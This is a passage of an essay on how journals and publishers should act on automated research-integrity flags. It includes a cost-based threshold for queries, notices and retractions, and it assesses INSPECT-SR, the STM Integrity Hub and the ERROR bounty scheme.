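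Knowledgespeak, a publishing trade outlet, recommends that requests to authors not imply wrongdoing, because permitted reuse, overlap with a preprint or a corrected file may explain a flag. It also recommends recording what the tool flagged, who reviewed it, what they checked, how the author replied, and why the case was closed or escalated.

An organisation that issues flags should name a person responsible for each one, so that the paper's author has someone to persuade. Flags can then be released only as fast as people can read them, which will delay some correct warnings. But if nobody reads the flags first, the work of checking them falls on the authors, as it did with statcheck's PubPeer reports. The rule should be looser for individual critics, who may face retaliation or lawsuits if they sign their names. Readers can still judge an anonymous critic's claim if the critic publishes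 all the evidence.

A wrong flag can remain in places such as PubPeer, a project's website or another publisher's records after the author has refuted it. Whoever issued the flag should keep a list of where it appears and correct it everywhere. A note explaining the mistake is better than silent deletion, because people who saw the accusation need to learn that it was wrong. Withdrawing a flag doesn't delay any warning, but a dishonest author may use legal threats to get an accurate one removed, so someone other than the author and the original critic should decide disputed cases.

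### Matching the action to the evidence

A journal should take stronger action only as the evidence becomes stronger:

| What is known | Reasonable action |
|---|---|
| A tool has raised a flag | Have someone read the passage |
| A person has confirmed the discrepancy | Ask the author for an explanation and data |
| The reply leaves serious doubt about the findings | Publish an expression of concern |
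| Data, code or expert analysis has shown what is wrong | Correct the paper, or retract it if the findings are unreliable |
| Evidence suggests that a particular person acted deliberately or recklessly | Refer the case to the university for a misconduct inquiry |

A case does not have to go through every row. A blot with copied bands may justify a referral while the journal is still waiting for the author's data.

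How sure a journal should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a flagged paper is faulty, A the cost of acting against a sound paper, and M the cost of leaving a faulty one alone. If action prevents all of M, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × A and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. Acting is better when

p > A / (A + M)

Suppose a missed fault would waste 40 hours of other researchers' time. The journal estimates the harm to the author of a sound paper in the same unit:

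| Action | Cost if the paper is sound | Probability of a fault needed |
|---|---|---|
| Private query | 2 hours | 5% |
| Expression of concern | 160 hours | 80% |
| Retraction | 760 hours | 95% |

When 2% of papers are faulty, the example tool has a precision of 27%, which justifies a private query but not a public notice. If an independent second check raised precision to 87%, that would justify an expression of concern, but the journal would need further evidence, such as the raw data, to retract the paper.

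The more harm a missed fault would do, the less certain a journal needs to be before it acts. If the paper reports a drug trial and a missed fault would do harm equivalent to 640 hours, an expression of concern is justified when the probability of a fault is only 20%. That threshold assumes the journal must act now or never, but it can check the paper first, even though the tool's flag alone may be enough to meet the threshold. Suppose the harm builds up at 20 hours a month and a thorough check takes one month. Waiting for the check does 20 hours of harm if the paper is faulty, while publishing a notice immediately does 160 if it is sound. Immediate publication is therefore justified only if the probability of a fault is at least 160/180, or 89%. An early warning on weak evidence makes sense only if serious harm could occur before anyone can check.

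These figures for harm are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones. A false accusation harms the accused author and a missed fault harms readers and patients, but the tool's operator may suffer from neither, so the operator should not choose the threshold alone. The calculation also can't determine whether someone is guilty of misconduct, because a university must meet the same standard of proof however harmful the suspected fraud would be.

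### Three existing schemes

INSPECT-SR (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for people who write systematic reviews, which combine the results of many trials. Its 21 checks cover problems such as retraction notices, missing trial registration, duplicated figures and impossible averages. Two reviewers assess each trial separately, agree on whether they have no, some or serious concerns, and record their reasons. No fixed number of problems determines the rating. Reviewers are also advised to contact the trial's authors about anything unclear. They then leave out trials with serious concerns and test whether including those with some concerns changes the review's findings.

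Wilkinson and colleagues say that INSPECT-SR is not a test for fraud and that concerns about a trial are not an accusation of misconduct. Cochrane, which publishes many systematic reviews, likewise says in *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* that proof of deliberate wrongdoing is not required. This is a suitable standard because reviewers only need to decide whether they can rely on a trial.

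In user testing, assessing one trial took a median of 45 minutes. At that rate, two people each assessing 30 trials would need about 45 hours in total. Mo and colleagues suggest prioritizing trials that automated checks have flagged, while Wilkinson and colleagues recommend assessing every eligible trial. Checking only flagged trials would save time, but it would miss carefully invented data that had passed the automated checks.

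Nobody knows how accurate the INSPECT-SR checklist is. Of 40 testers, 37 thought their own judgements were reasonable, but that doesn't measure accuracy. Wilkinson and colleagues rightly warn against judging its accuracy against retractions, since journals' decisions to retract are partly arbitrary. Researchers could instead compare the checklist's results with independent examinations of individual patient data.

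Publishers share a screening system, the STM Integrity Hub, run by the publishers' association STM. More than 35 publishers use it to screen over 125,000 papers a month, and it intercepts about 1,000 suspected paper mill submissions, according to STM. By September 2025 it included 15 independent tools (STM, 2025). Sharing lets publishers notice problems that a single journal can't, such as a manuscript submitted to several journals at once. Because the screening happens before publication, the public doesn't see wrong flags.

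But 1,000 out of 125,000 is 0.8%, so a screen with a 0.8% false positive rate would intercept that many papers even if every submission were sound. STM's figure counts suspicions, not confirmed cases. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Research Integrity Hub* (2024) also describes a shared watch list of fake internet domains and email addresses. A wrong entry could affect an honest author at multiple publishers, so authors need a way to have entries corrected across the whole system.

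The third scheme, the University of Bern's *ERROR*, pays people to find mistakes, as technology companies pay for reports of software bugs. It started in 2024 with 250,000 Swiss francs and psychology papers as its first targets, according to George Washington University's *European Academics Seeking Investigators* (2024). The Publication Plan's *Uncovering scientific errors* (2024) explains that authors agree to take part, and that their payments and the reviewers' depend partly on the errors found. In The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, early participants Russell Poldrack and Jan Wessel argue that researchers should remove the stigma from honest mistakes.

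Authors agree to each review in advance, so it does not come as a surprise accusation. But those with something to hide can refuse, so the scheme is unlikely to catch fraud and can't show how common errors are in psychology. Paying reviewers more for severe errors gives them a reason to exaggerate, so someone else should judge severity. The reviewed papers could help test automated tools, because experts have already searched them closely for real errors.

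### Fast open flagging or restraint

The strongest argument for speed is that unreliable papers keep influencing other work while journals deliberate. Mo and colleagues cite a study of 847 systematic reviews that included trials later retracted. Removing those trials reversed the direction of the combined result in 8.4% of the affected analyses. Evidence from 68 distorted reviews had reached 157 clinical guideline documents, and only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction. When Cochrane reviewers applied an integrity check to trials of ivermectin for COVID-19, they excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials, and the remaining evidence showed no clear reduction in deaths.

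Public flags also let other people join the investigation, and they put pressure on journals that ignore private letters. But when faults are rare, most of the authors named in an unchecked list may have done nothing wrong. Specialists then spend their time correcting the tool, as happened after the astrophysics audit. Readers who see enough false alarms may start to ignore correct flags too.

How soon a project publishes a flag should depend on how easily others can check it. Once a person has confirmed that a cited work doesn't exist or that a total is wrong, there is little reason to wait, beyond giving the author a short time to reply. A fraud score, a claim that an error is "major" or a suspicion about someone's motives needs much more work before publication. Projects with thousands of unchecked flags can still ask volunteers to sort them without posting the authors' names publicly.
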